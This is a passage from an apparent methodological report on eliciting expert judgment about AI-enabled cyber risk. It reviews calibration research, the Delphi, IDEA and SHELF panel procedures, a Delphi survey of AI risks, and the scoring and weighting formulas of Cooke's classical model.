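None of the 33 studies was about cybersecurity. But Julie Ryan, Thomas Mazzuchi, Cooke and colleagues had applied Cooke's classical model to it in *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012). They asked security specialists seed questions alongside questions about attacks, in interviews, and used the answers to build probability distributions for models of cyberattacks. So it is possible to write seed questions for cybersecurity specialists, even though good data on attacks are scarce.

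A larger study, *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2013), tested whether an analyst could identify well-calibrated experts without seed questions. It covered 271 people in four surveys on different parts of cybersecurity. Experience and self-rated knowledge had no significant correlation with calibration. Agreement with the other experts was a better indicator, with an average correlation of 0.41.

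A correlation of 0.41 is useful but fairly weak, since it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in calibration. Agreement with other experts is also likely to be least informative about new kinds of attack. If most specialists underestimate what an AI model can do on a guarded network, those who agree with them will make the same mistake.

### Why reputation is a poor guide

Organisers often choose experts for their experience, publications or standing among colleagues. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this practice in six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do, then answered five to ten factual questions.

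Participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. Correlations between their self-ratings and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants had only heard each other's one-minute introductions. The ratings generally rose with years of experience and sometimes with publications or qualifications.

But the ratings did not reliably predict whose best guesses were accurate. The correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the participants discussed their answers, and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards. A negative correlation means that higher-status experts were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant, though groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to detect a modest relationship. Five of the six correlations were negative after discussion, so status may help predict accuracy,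 but much less than the participants expected.

People may be better at judging which of their own answers are good than at judging how they compare with others. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Those who rated their overall expertise higher were no more accurate. But higher self-ratings on the subject of a particular claim were associated with slightly better accuracy on that claim, and estimates with narrower intervals tended to be better.

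Credentials predict so little partly because stating uncertainty is a separate skill. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, distinguish knowledge of a subject from the ability to adapt that knowledge to new circumstances and express it in numbers and probabilities. Degrees and publications mainly show knowledge of the subject. A security consultant might have investigated hundreds of break-ins without ever writing down a probability and checking it against the outcome.

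Experts also learn less from experience when feedback is poor. Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters improve with experience because they soon find out whether they were right. Someone who investigates successful ransomware attacks may rarely hear about failed ones, and so may learn little about the success rate even over a long career.

### How much comes from the question format

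Some apparent overconfidence comes from the way researchers ask for intervals. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were than when they gave intervals. Random variation in width could explain part of the overconfidence in intervals. If an expert's 90% intervals are the right width on average, but some are too narrow and others too wide, the narrow ones add more misses than the wide ones prevent, so fewer than 90% contain the true value. But the main cause was that the intervals were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% of the width they needed.

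How overconfident people are also depends on the confidence level they are asked for. David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right and their 50% intervals were too wide. People may have trouble picturing the rare outcomes that a 90% interval has to include. They may also give narrow intervals to be helpful. If a manager asks when a repair will be finished, "between Tuesday and Thursday" is more useful than "some time this year", though the second is more likely to be right.

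These findings weaken the claim that people are overconfident in general, but they don't make a 90% interval safe to use. A simulation treats the interval as having a 90% chance of containing the true value, whatever the expert meant by it. Asking for 70% intervals may produce better answers, but an analyst who needs to know about rare disasters then has to assume the shape of the distribution outside the interval.

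### What reduces overconfidence

Training and feedback help, at least on similar questions. Alpert and Raiffa gave a group of people their results on a first set of questions, explained calibration to them and told them how others had done. The share of true answers outside their 98% ranges then fell from 34% to 19%, still far above the 2% expected if the ranges were well calibrated.

In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tried much more training, with 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. So a short training session is probably worthwhile before an AI risk study, but good results on practice questions about geography would not show that the experts are well calibrated about cyberattacks.

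In the four-step format that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how likely the range is to contain the true value. In the older three-point format, the analyst sets the confidence level in advance.

Suppose an expert gives a range of 50 to 200 attacks, with a best guess of 90, and is 60% sure the true number is in that range. To turn this into a 90% interval, the analyst can move each bound 1.5 times as far from the best guess, which gives 30 to 255. The expert doesn't have to estimate a 90% interval, but the result depends on the analyst's rule for stretching the range.

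Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that the four-step format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations compared with the three-point format. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could range from negligible to very large. Experts using the four-step format were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points. In earlier studies, specialists' 80% intervals had contained the truth only 49% to 65% of the time, a shortfall of 15 to 31 points. But the Australian defence study also used four-step questions, and its average expert's intervals contained the truth only 36% of the time.

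The benefit may come from letting experts choose the confidence level rather than from asking for the bounds first. Starting with the bounds is supposed to stop people from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on either side. But in three experiments with 550 participants in 2020, asking for the best guess before or after the interval made no difference to how well calibrated the intervals were.

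Other formats don't require people to state an interval. In Haran's method, people give a probability for each of a set of bins that together cover every possible value, so they have to consider extreme values before dismissing them. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people make a series of relative judgments, and a computer works out a range consistent with them. Across four experiments, this greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods in which people stated values directly, and it produced more accurate best guesses. Both methods take more effort per question, which would be a problem for a study like SaferAI's, where each expert already had to make 50 estimates twice.

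An analyst could instead widen everyone's intervals by a fixed factor. Under the bell-curve assumption, a typical laboratory participant would need a factor of about 2.4, and someone with the Australian panel's 36% hit rate would need about 3.5. But a contributor to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, argues that the problem is psychological and no mathematical correction will work consistently. The large differences between experts support this view. A factor of 3.5 would make a well-calibrated expert's intervals far too wide, and might still be too small for an expert whose best guesses are consistently too low.

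## How Delphi and the IDEA protocol run a panel

Experts on a panel can help one another, because one may know about an attack or a technique that the rest have missed. But people in groups tend to defer to whoever is most senior or confident, and Burgman and colleagues found that status is a poor guide to accuracy. Delphi, IDEA and SHELF are procedures for sharing knowledge without this deference. They differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and whether they have to agree in the end.

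### Delphi

Suppose five investigators estimate the chance that a criminal group using a particular AI model, once inside a company's network, gains administrator control of it. In a Delphi study, a facilitator sends each investigator the question and they answer alone. Their estimates are 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.80. Nobody on the panel knows who gave which answer, so a junior investigator doesn't have to contradict a famous one in public. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, anonymity prevents groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves to preserve harmony, and stops dominant personalities from taking over.

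The facilitator then sends everyone a summary, which might give the median, 0.35, and the range of the middle half of the answers, 0.30 to 0.40. In some versions, people with extreme answers must also explain them. The investigator who said 0.80 might write that AI models are very good at finding passwords that staff have left in old files. The others can judge this argument without knowing whose it is. *BARD* (2020), which describes a related technique, warns that some of the biases of face-to-face groups may return if participants see each other's answers directly instead of through a facilitator.

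In the next round, each investigator privately keeps or changes their estimate, so nobody loses face by changing their mind. The facilitator sends out a new summary, and the rounds continue until the study meets its stopping rule. The facilitator then usually combines the final answers into one.

A study can stop when the experts agree, when their answers stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), a Delphi study about software, required agreement, defined as the middle half of the ratings spanning no more than one point and a standard deviation of at most 1.5. Such a rule seems risky for estimates of harm, because the facilitator keeps asking dissenters to reconsider until they give in or drop out. Stopping when answers are stable allows disagreement to remain. A fixed number of rounds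 is easiest to plan, and few Delphi studies go beyond two or three.

### IDEA

Written summaries clear up misunderstandings slowly. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, mentions a Delphi study that tried to elicit probability distributions and had long delays, possibly because the experts could not talk to each other or to the facilitator. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which SaferAI used with its cyber specialists, adds a discussion.

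Each expert first investigates the question and answers it alone. For a quantity, the expert uses the four-step format that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested, giving a lower bound, an upper bound, a best guess and a confidence level for the range. For the probability of a single event, experts using IDEA leave out the confidence level. The range then has a looser meaning because nobody can check it. If an expert puts the chance of a major worm next year between 5% and 15%, the appearance of a worm doesn't show whether the range was right. Asking how many of 100 attempts will succeed avoids this problem because the count can be checked against the range.

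The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them, in person or online. The facilitator encourages them to compare evidence and explain how they interpreted the question. In the example, the investigator who said 0.80 might have been picturing a company with no security staff on duty at night. People may reveal their estimates by defending them, so this stage is less anonymous than Delphi. Each expert then makes a second estimate privately, which restores anonymity, and the analyst combines these estimates with a mathematical rule.

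IDEA does not seek consensus, because experts under pressure to agree may say they agree when they don't. If the five investigators settled on 0.40, an official would not learn that one of them still believed 0.80, which could matter a great deal if the damage at 0.80 were unacceptable. Keeping the separate answers also lets anyone check how the analyst derived the final figure from them.

### SHELF

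The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) asks the group to agree on a single distribution. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. The experts train on a practice problem, declare their interests and list the evidence they rely on. Each expert then privately estimates the quantity's minimum, maximum, median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows the curves to the group. The group discusses them and works towards a single distribution. The facilitator then tells the group what that distribution implies, and the group can adjust it.

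Experts who have just argued for 0.35 and 0.80 may never hold the same opinion, so a SHELF facilitator asks them what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. They might agree on a distribution centred near 0.45 that gives values near 0.80 a reasonable probability. This is easier to accept than a compromise on their own views, and the distribution's width reflects some of their disagreement. But the group chooses the width, so a persuasive member can still narrow it.

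Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with two mathematical ways of combining answers, using one panel that was helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. On questions with known answers, all three methods beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best. But one panel is weak evidence. SHELF also adds a discussion, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it did best because the experts agreed on one distribution.

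### Does a second round make the answers more accurate?

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical combination of individuals' answers in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. Ignoring ties, luck alone would rarely produce 12 wins out of 14. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi groups did better five times, worse once and about the same twice. This is weaker evidence, because luck alone would produce five or more wins out of six about 11% of the time. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These tallies don't measure how large the improvements were.

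Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets*, later found less difference when they gave 227 people ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four methods, though Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. But Graefe and Armstrong had chosen a task in which no participant held special information, so the groups had little to share. An AI risk panel that combines ransomware investigators with people who test models should gain more from sharing information.

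The main test of IDEA came from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants, from self-taught specialists to intelligence analysts, used IDEA on 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a given date. They worked in groups of about ten. Hanea and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

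2 × (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who raises their forecast from 0.70 to 0.80 improves their score from 0.18 to 0.08 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.98 to 1.28 if it doesn't.

Most participants who changed their forecasts after the discussion moved towards the actual outcome. Hanea and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. Among people who had answered at least 20 questions, those who commented more and shared or read more material scored better. This fits the idea that discussion helps, although keen participants would probably have done better anyway.

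Participants also gave narrower ranges after the discussion. These were not reliably more accurate, and the narrowing was not significantly linked to how active a participant had been. Hanea and colleagues suspect that people became more confident just from seeing other people's ranges. That is worrying for a risk panel, because most experts' ranges are already too narrow before any discussion.

### Agreement and accuracy

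Suppose the five investigators see only the median and the middle half of the answers, without any reasons. In the second round they say 0.30, 0.35, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. The gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.15, but if the true rate is 0.70, the average has moved further from it, from 0.41 to 0.37. The investigator who was nearly right lowered their answer after seeing that everyone else disagreed. If the others had read the argument about old passwords, they might have raised their answers instead. Hanea and colleagues cite research suggesting that feedback improves accuracy only when it includes reasons.

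Even a good discussion can only correct a mistake that somebody in the group notices. If all five investigators imagine an unguarded network like Zero Energy when the question is about a company with a security team, they may all give similar, confident answers that are much too high, and adding more people who imagine the same kind of network wouldn't help.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes three trial panels, including two on which experts understood a term or question differently. On a panel about leaking valves, the experts meant several different things by "common cause failure", a standard term in their field. Training, group meetings and individual interviews had not revealed this, and they discovered it only when they presented their answers to each other. On a panel about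 human error, the question was how likely condition X was to lead to consequence Y, but several experts estimated how often X occurs. One of them still misunderstood after repeated explanations, so the organiser left that expert's answer out.

The questions in a cyber risk model can cause the same confusion. An expert asked for the chance that an attacker who is already inside will gain administrator control may mistakenly include the chance of getting in. In the NRC's cases, disagreement among the experts revealed the mistake, which would have gone unnoticed if they had all misread the question in the same way.

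Running separate groups is a partial check on agreement within each group. The judgments of SaferAI's two groups of cyber specialists moved further apart during discussion. Agreement is more reassuring when it follows new evidence, as it did after a laboratory trial tested biology specialists' predictions.

### A Delphi study of AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used Delphi with 272 specialists to compare 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. They recruited panellists through a database of researchers and professionals, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited through the database and recommendations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to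 research or policy. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

Panellists rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Severe" covered up to a million deaths or $100 million to $10 billion in financial losses. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion did not fit any level because Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for "catastrophic" after a pilot with six experts.

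The $100 billion threshold is hard to interpret, so panellists who expect the same future could give very different probabilities of catastrophe. GovAI's central estimate for the cost of cybercrime is about $500 billion a year, or $2.5 trillion over five years. If a panellist counted all the extra cybercrime due to AI, a 4% increase would reach the threshold. Another panellist might picture a single disaster, or focus on the words "economic collapse", which appear beside the figure on the scale.

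The panellists gave separate ratings for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further AI-specific measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid anchoring panellists on a particular policy, but acknowledge that they may have imagined different measures.

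The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, panellists saw anonymous comments and charts of the previous answers, and could revise their ratings. The survey form already contained their earlier answers. This saved work but made it easy to leave a rating unchanged, so stable answers may partly reflect inertia. In all, 214 people (79%) completed the three rounds.

The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual had these average probabilities of catastrophe by 2030:

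| Risk | Business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five were still above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%. These figures can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several categories. The panel considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave governments and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for reducing the risks.

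Panellists still disagreed a lot after three rounds. When they picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. They agreed more about extremes than about moderate cases. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the study's standard for consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues did not apply a consensus rule to severity, and found that panellists differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

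The confidence intervals in the table show uncertainty about the panel's average, not how widely opinions varied. About 120 panellists claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all of them rated that risk, an interval from 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. With an average of 21.5% and no answers below zero, many panellists must then have answered close to zero while others gave very high figures.

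The average also depends on who took part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about a risk are probably more likely to specialise in it and to answer a survey about it. They chose specialists over generalists with good forecasting records because the 24 risks required technical knowledge, but they had no seed questions to test how well calibrated the specialists were.

The study can help a government decide which risks deserve tests, but not how to interpret a particular test result, because its questions didn't include one. The category "weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from states' autonomous weapons to a lone criminal with a chatbot, and even a much narrower category would not be enough. Suppose experts put the risk of some catastrophe at 21% and think a model has an even chance of passing a certain test. They might believe that the risk is 30% if it passes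 and 12% if it fails, or 21% either way. They would give the same survey answer in both cases, although the test result would have no bearing on their risk estimate in the second. To interpret Zero Energy, a panel would have to estimate the harm both with and without the result.

### Choosing the panel

The NRC recommends far fewer people for panels that meet and argue. In its trials, workshops became less effective with more than six or seven experts giving estimates, because nobody could properly consider so many arguments. A questionnaire can include hundreds of people, but they can't question each other as deeply. The NRC also advises against holding workshop sessions for more than three consecutive days, because of fatigue.

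Each choice of expert matters more on a small panel. The NRC looks for people who know the subject, can judge other views fairly and will undergo training. Together, they should represent the range of opinion among specialists. The guidance quotes a warning that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. For example, five people from one security company might agree because they have investigated similar customers.

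Questions about AI and crime also require several kinds of knowledge, which one person rarely has. The valve panel had the same problem, and most of its members answered every question, including those outside their speciality. Neither the organisers nor the reviewers thought this worked well. The NRC suggests finding people who are comfortable with all the subjects, or narrowing the problem until enough qualified people are available.

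The people who know an AI model best often work for the company that built it and have an interest in the answer. The NRC generally excludes employees of the companies it regulates, and people who receive substantial support from them, unless their knowledge is unique. It also has a separate role for "resource experts", who present data and answer technical questions but do not give estimates. In that role, a developer's engineer could explain how a test ran, and independent specialists could then judge what it implies for crime.

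The study's sponsor can also influence it. On the valve panel, observers from the sponsor joined the technical discussion to explain how they would use the results, and the experts felt pressure from them. The NRC suggests giving observers a fixed time to comment at the end of each day. It also has experts take turns presenting their estimates, so that the most persuasive person doesn't always lead the discussion.

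The NRC differs most clearly from Delphi on anonymity. Its experts must be willing to have their names published with their judgments, because people who use the results want to know where they came from. Saeri and colleagues named many panellists as co-authors but kept their answers anonymous, so readers can't check whether people from AI companies gave lower estimates. A panel could hide names from its own members until the final estimates are in, then publish who gave each one. That would protect junior experts from pressure during the discussion, but experts may still answer cautiously if they know that their employers will read their answers.

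## How Cooke's classical model scores and weights experts

Cooke's classical model combines a panel's estimates by weighting experts by how well they do on seed questions. A plain average would give a badly overconfident expert as much influence as a well-calibrated one.

In the original version, an analyst interviews each expert separately, though later studies have also used workshops and video calls. The experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed and target question. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the aim as "rational consensus", which means that everyone commits in advance to the rule for combining the answers, even though the experts don't have to agree on an answer.

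### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between the 5% and 50% quantiles, 45% between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and 5% above the 95% quantile. For 20 seed questions, the expected counts in the four bins are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

The analyst counts the true answers in each bin and measures how far the counts are from the expected ones:

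statistic = 2N × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

N is the number of seeds, s is the share of true answers that fell in a bin, and p is the share that should have. The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. Suppose expert A's counts are exactly 1, 9, 9 and 1. Then s equals p in every bin, each logarithm is zero, and so is the statistic. Expert B's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, which gives:

40 × [2 × 0.20 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.45)] ≈ 12.4

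Even a well-calibrated expert will rarely match the expected counts exactly, because of chance. If the seeds are independent and there are enough of them, a well-calibrated expert's statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three, because the four shares must add up to 100%). The calibration score is the p-value, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large. B's statistic of 12.4 gives a score of about 0.006, while A gets the highest possible score, 1.

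Two more invented experts show what else affects the score:

| Expert | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 15 | 1 | 8.7 | 0.03 |

B is overconfident, because eight answers fall outside the 90% intervals when the expected number is two. C's intervals contain every answer, so they may be too wide, but 20 seeds are too few to show this clearly. D's intervals contain 18 of the 20 answers, which is the expected number. But 16 of the answers are above D's medians, so D usually guesses too low, which a hit rate would not show.

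The score does not measure how close an expert's medians are to the truth. Seeds usually have different units, such as dollars and days, so there is no simple way to average the errors.

Small differences between scores mean little. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give the same 90% intervals for ten seeds and differ only in four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. The model puts a true answer that equals the median in the lower bin, so this expert's counts are 1, 6, 2 and 1, for a score of 0.39. The other's counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, for a score of 0.83. Hanea and Nane therefore advise analysts to treat any score above about 0.05 as good and not to read much into differences above that level. But the weights are proportional to the exact scores, so the expert with the perfect medians would get only about half the other's weight if their information scores were similar.

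### The information score and the weights

An expert who gives very wide intervals can be well calibrated and still tell the analyst very little. The model therefore has a second score, which is higher when experts concentrate their probability in a narrower range.

For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. A person who knew nothing might spread their probability evenly over this range. The information score measures how far an expert's distribution is from that even spread:

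information = Σ p × ln(p ÷ r)

Here r is the share of the range's width in each of the expert's four bins. The analyst averages the result over the seeds. If the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane recommend measuring widths on a logarithmic scale.

For a percentage that can range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 has an information score of 0.55. With quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, the interval is half as wide and the score is about twice as high, at 1.15. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, even though their interval is three times as wide as the one from 40 to 60, because the expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

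Experts can raise their own information scores by moving their quantiles closer together, whether or not they know more. An extreme quantile from one expert also raises the other experts' information scores, because it widens the range.

The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, then scales the weights so that they add up to 100%. Suppose A's information score is 0.8 and B's is 1.6. A's product is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and B's is 0.006 × 1.6 ≈ 0.01. B gets about 1% of the weight, even though B's information score is twice A's.

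Calibration also dominates in real studies. Among 322 experts in studies before 2006, information scores ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81, while calibration scores on a single panel can differ by a factor of millions. Information therefore serves mainly to distinguish between experts with similar calibration. Cooke intended this, because a poorly calibrated expert who gives narrow intervals is overconfident.

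The combined estimate is a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions, called a linear pool. Suppose expert A thinks there is a 10% chance that more than half of a gang's 100 ransomware attempts would succeed, and expert B thinks the chance is 40%. If A has nearly all the weight, the combined probability is just over 10%. With equal weights, it would be 25%.

To build each distribution, the analyst spreads the probability evenly between each pair of adjacent quantiles from the expert and adds a short tail at each end of the range. The short tails are a problem for estimates of disasters. The true answer to a target question is unknown, so the range depends only on the experts' quantiles. If the lowest 5% quantile for the damage from a cyberattack is close to zero and the highest 95% quantile is $10 billion, the range ends at about $11 billion. The combined distribution gives no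 probability to damage above that amount unless the analyst widens the range.

### The cut-off

The model gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical appendix based on Cooke's courses, the cut-off is meant to ensure that experts get the highest expected score in the long run only if they state what they really believe.

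This requirement doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off. For each one, the analyst combines the remaining experts' distributions, scores the result on the seeds as if it came from another expert, and multiplies its calibration and information scores. The analyst then chooses the cut-off with the highest product. In the example, a cut-off of 0.006 keeps both experts, and a cut-off of 1 keeps only A.

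An analyst could instead search directly for the weights that give the best combined score. But according to the appendix, such weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did, and experts might distort their answers to influence the result.

Dropping low-scoring experts often leaves very few. Only 140 of 530 experts in 49 studies from 2006 to 2019 had calibration scores above 0.05, and the best and worst scores in a study generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. After optimisation, one or two experts typically have nearly all the weight.

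Hanea and Nane point out that experts with zero weight can still affect the result, because their quantiles help set the range. In a study of melting ice sheets, only two experts had any weight, but removing one of the others lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. Both scores are still good by Hanea and Nane's standard.

Choosing the best-calibrated experts doesn't guarantee the best combination either. In the Australian study of aircraft losses, three experts tied at 0.928, the highest score possible with 13 seeds, but their combination scored lower than each did alone. Leaving one of them out restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlations between the experts' answers caused the drop, but don't know how.

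In one version of the model, each expert's weight varies by question, depending on how informative the expert is on that question. An expert who knows less about phishing than about ransomware can give wider intervals on phishing and so get less weight there. This works only if experts can tell which questions they know less about.

### When seeds share a cause

The chi-square distribution is the right comparison only if the seed questions are independent. If a single surge in attacks pushes the true answers to eight seed questions above an expert's 95% quantiles, the calibration score counts eight separate failures.

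The appendix defends the assumption of independence as a choice, arguing that an expert who would widen later intervals after seeing the first few misses is still learning, and that a decision-maker wants experts who don't need to learn during the study. But Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that misses can occur together even for an ideal expert, who gives the right probabilities for each question given the evidence. Independence is therefore an additional requirement that a well-calibrated expert may not meet.

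Calleo measures the problem with a design effect, the average factor by which links between seeds increase the chance variation in the bin counts. The effective number of seeds is the actual number divided by the design effect. For example, 20 seeds with a design effect of 1.6 carry as much information as 12.5 independent ones.

Adding more seeds of the same kind helps less and less. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, the effective number can't exceed about 15, however many questions the analyst asks. (The correlation here is between how surprising the two true answers are to the expert.)

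Calleo simulated panels of six perfectly calibrated experts to see how often they would score below 0.05. With independent seeds, this should happen about 5% of the time.

| Seeds | Independent | Moderately related | Strongly related | Strongly related, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 14.3% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 4.3% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 10.3% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 25.8% | 39.1% | 10.8% |
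| 50 | 5.9% | 40.3% | 57.1% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 62.3% | 68.4% | 8.9% |

The highest figure, 68.4%, is for 100 seeds, far more than any of the 49 studies used. With 10 to 20 strongly related seeds, a more realistic number, about 14% to 25% of well-calibrated experts would fail. In another simulation, the experts who knew least were the most likely to fail unfairly, because they had less information about the shared cause.

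The correction can't restore the missing information. Calleo tested overconfident experts whose intervals were 65% of the proper width. With 30 independent seeds, 65% of these experts scored below 0.05. With moderately related seeds and a correction based on the true correlations, only about 34% did. Without the correction, 72% scored below 0.05, but so did 28% of the well-calibrated experts.

Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies of real panels, with 453 experts. Most of the studies had not recorded how their seeds were related, so Calleo recalculated the calibration scores under several assumed design effects. In the original scoring, 75% of the experts were below 0.05. The share falls to 61% with a design effect of 1.5 and to about 53% with a design effect of 2. Dependence between seeds could therefore account for some of the poor calibration scores in earlier research.

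The weights changed less, because the top experts usually remained at the top. A design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5% of the weight in 13 of the 45 studies, and a design effect of 2 did so in 20. A different expert received the most weight in only four studies, even with a design effect of 2.

Three of the studies asked about similar quantities in several regions and periods, so Calleo could estimate how closely their seeds were related. In a study of political violence, for instance, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. Calleo assumed that seeds were more closely related if they shared a region, a period or a type of quantity, and estimated the strength of the link from the pattern of surprises:

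| Study | Seeds | Effective number, main estimate | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8–15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10–15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8–14 |

The ranges are wide because each seed has only one true answer. If most of the answers are higher than an expert predicted, the expert may be biased, or one unexpected event may have raised them all, and the data can't fully separate these explanations. In the terrorism study, one expert's calibration score rose from 0.015 to 0.079 under the main estimate, but other assumptions gave values from 0.017 to 0.145. The overall results were more stable. All 15 experts in the political violence study scored below 0.001 before the correction, and the panel still looked poorly calibrated after it.

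Suppose the 20 seeds in the earlier example have a design effect of 1.6. The simplest correction divides B's statistic of 12.4 by 1.6 to get 7.8, which raises B's calibration score from 0.006 to about 0.05. A's statistic is zero, so its calibration score stays at 1. Multiplying B's new calibration score by its information score, which is also 1.6, gives 0.08. B then gets about 9% of the weight instead of 1%, and the combined chance that more than half of the 100 ransomware attempts succeed rises from just over 10% to about 13%.

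Existing software can already do this through its "calibration power" setting, which reduces the number of seeds used in the formula. The right setting here would be 1 ÷ 1.6, or about 63%. Calleo notes that Cooke and Goossens (1999), in their European Commission guide to the method, discouraged analysts from using the setting to steer results. Analysts can use an estimated design effect to justify a particular value, although they can still influence that value through their assumptions about which seeds are related.

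The correction makes the calibration score easier to interpret, but it didn't improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations. The uncorrected scores were too low for all experts, but they also reduced the weight of those who were badly calibrated.

### Choosing good seeds

The weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the target questions, so the seeds should come from the experts' own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, for both calibration and information.

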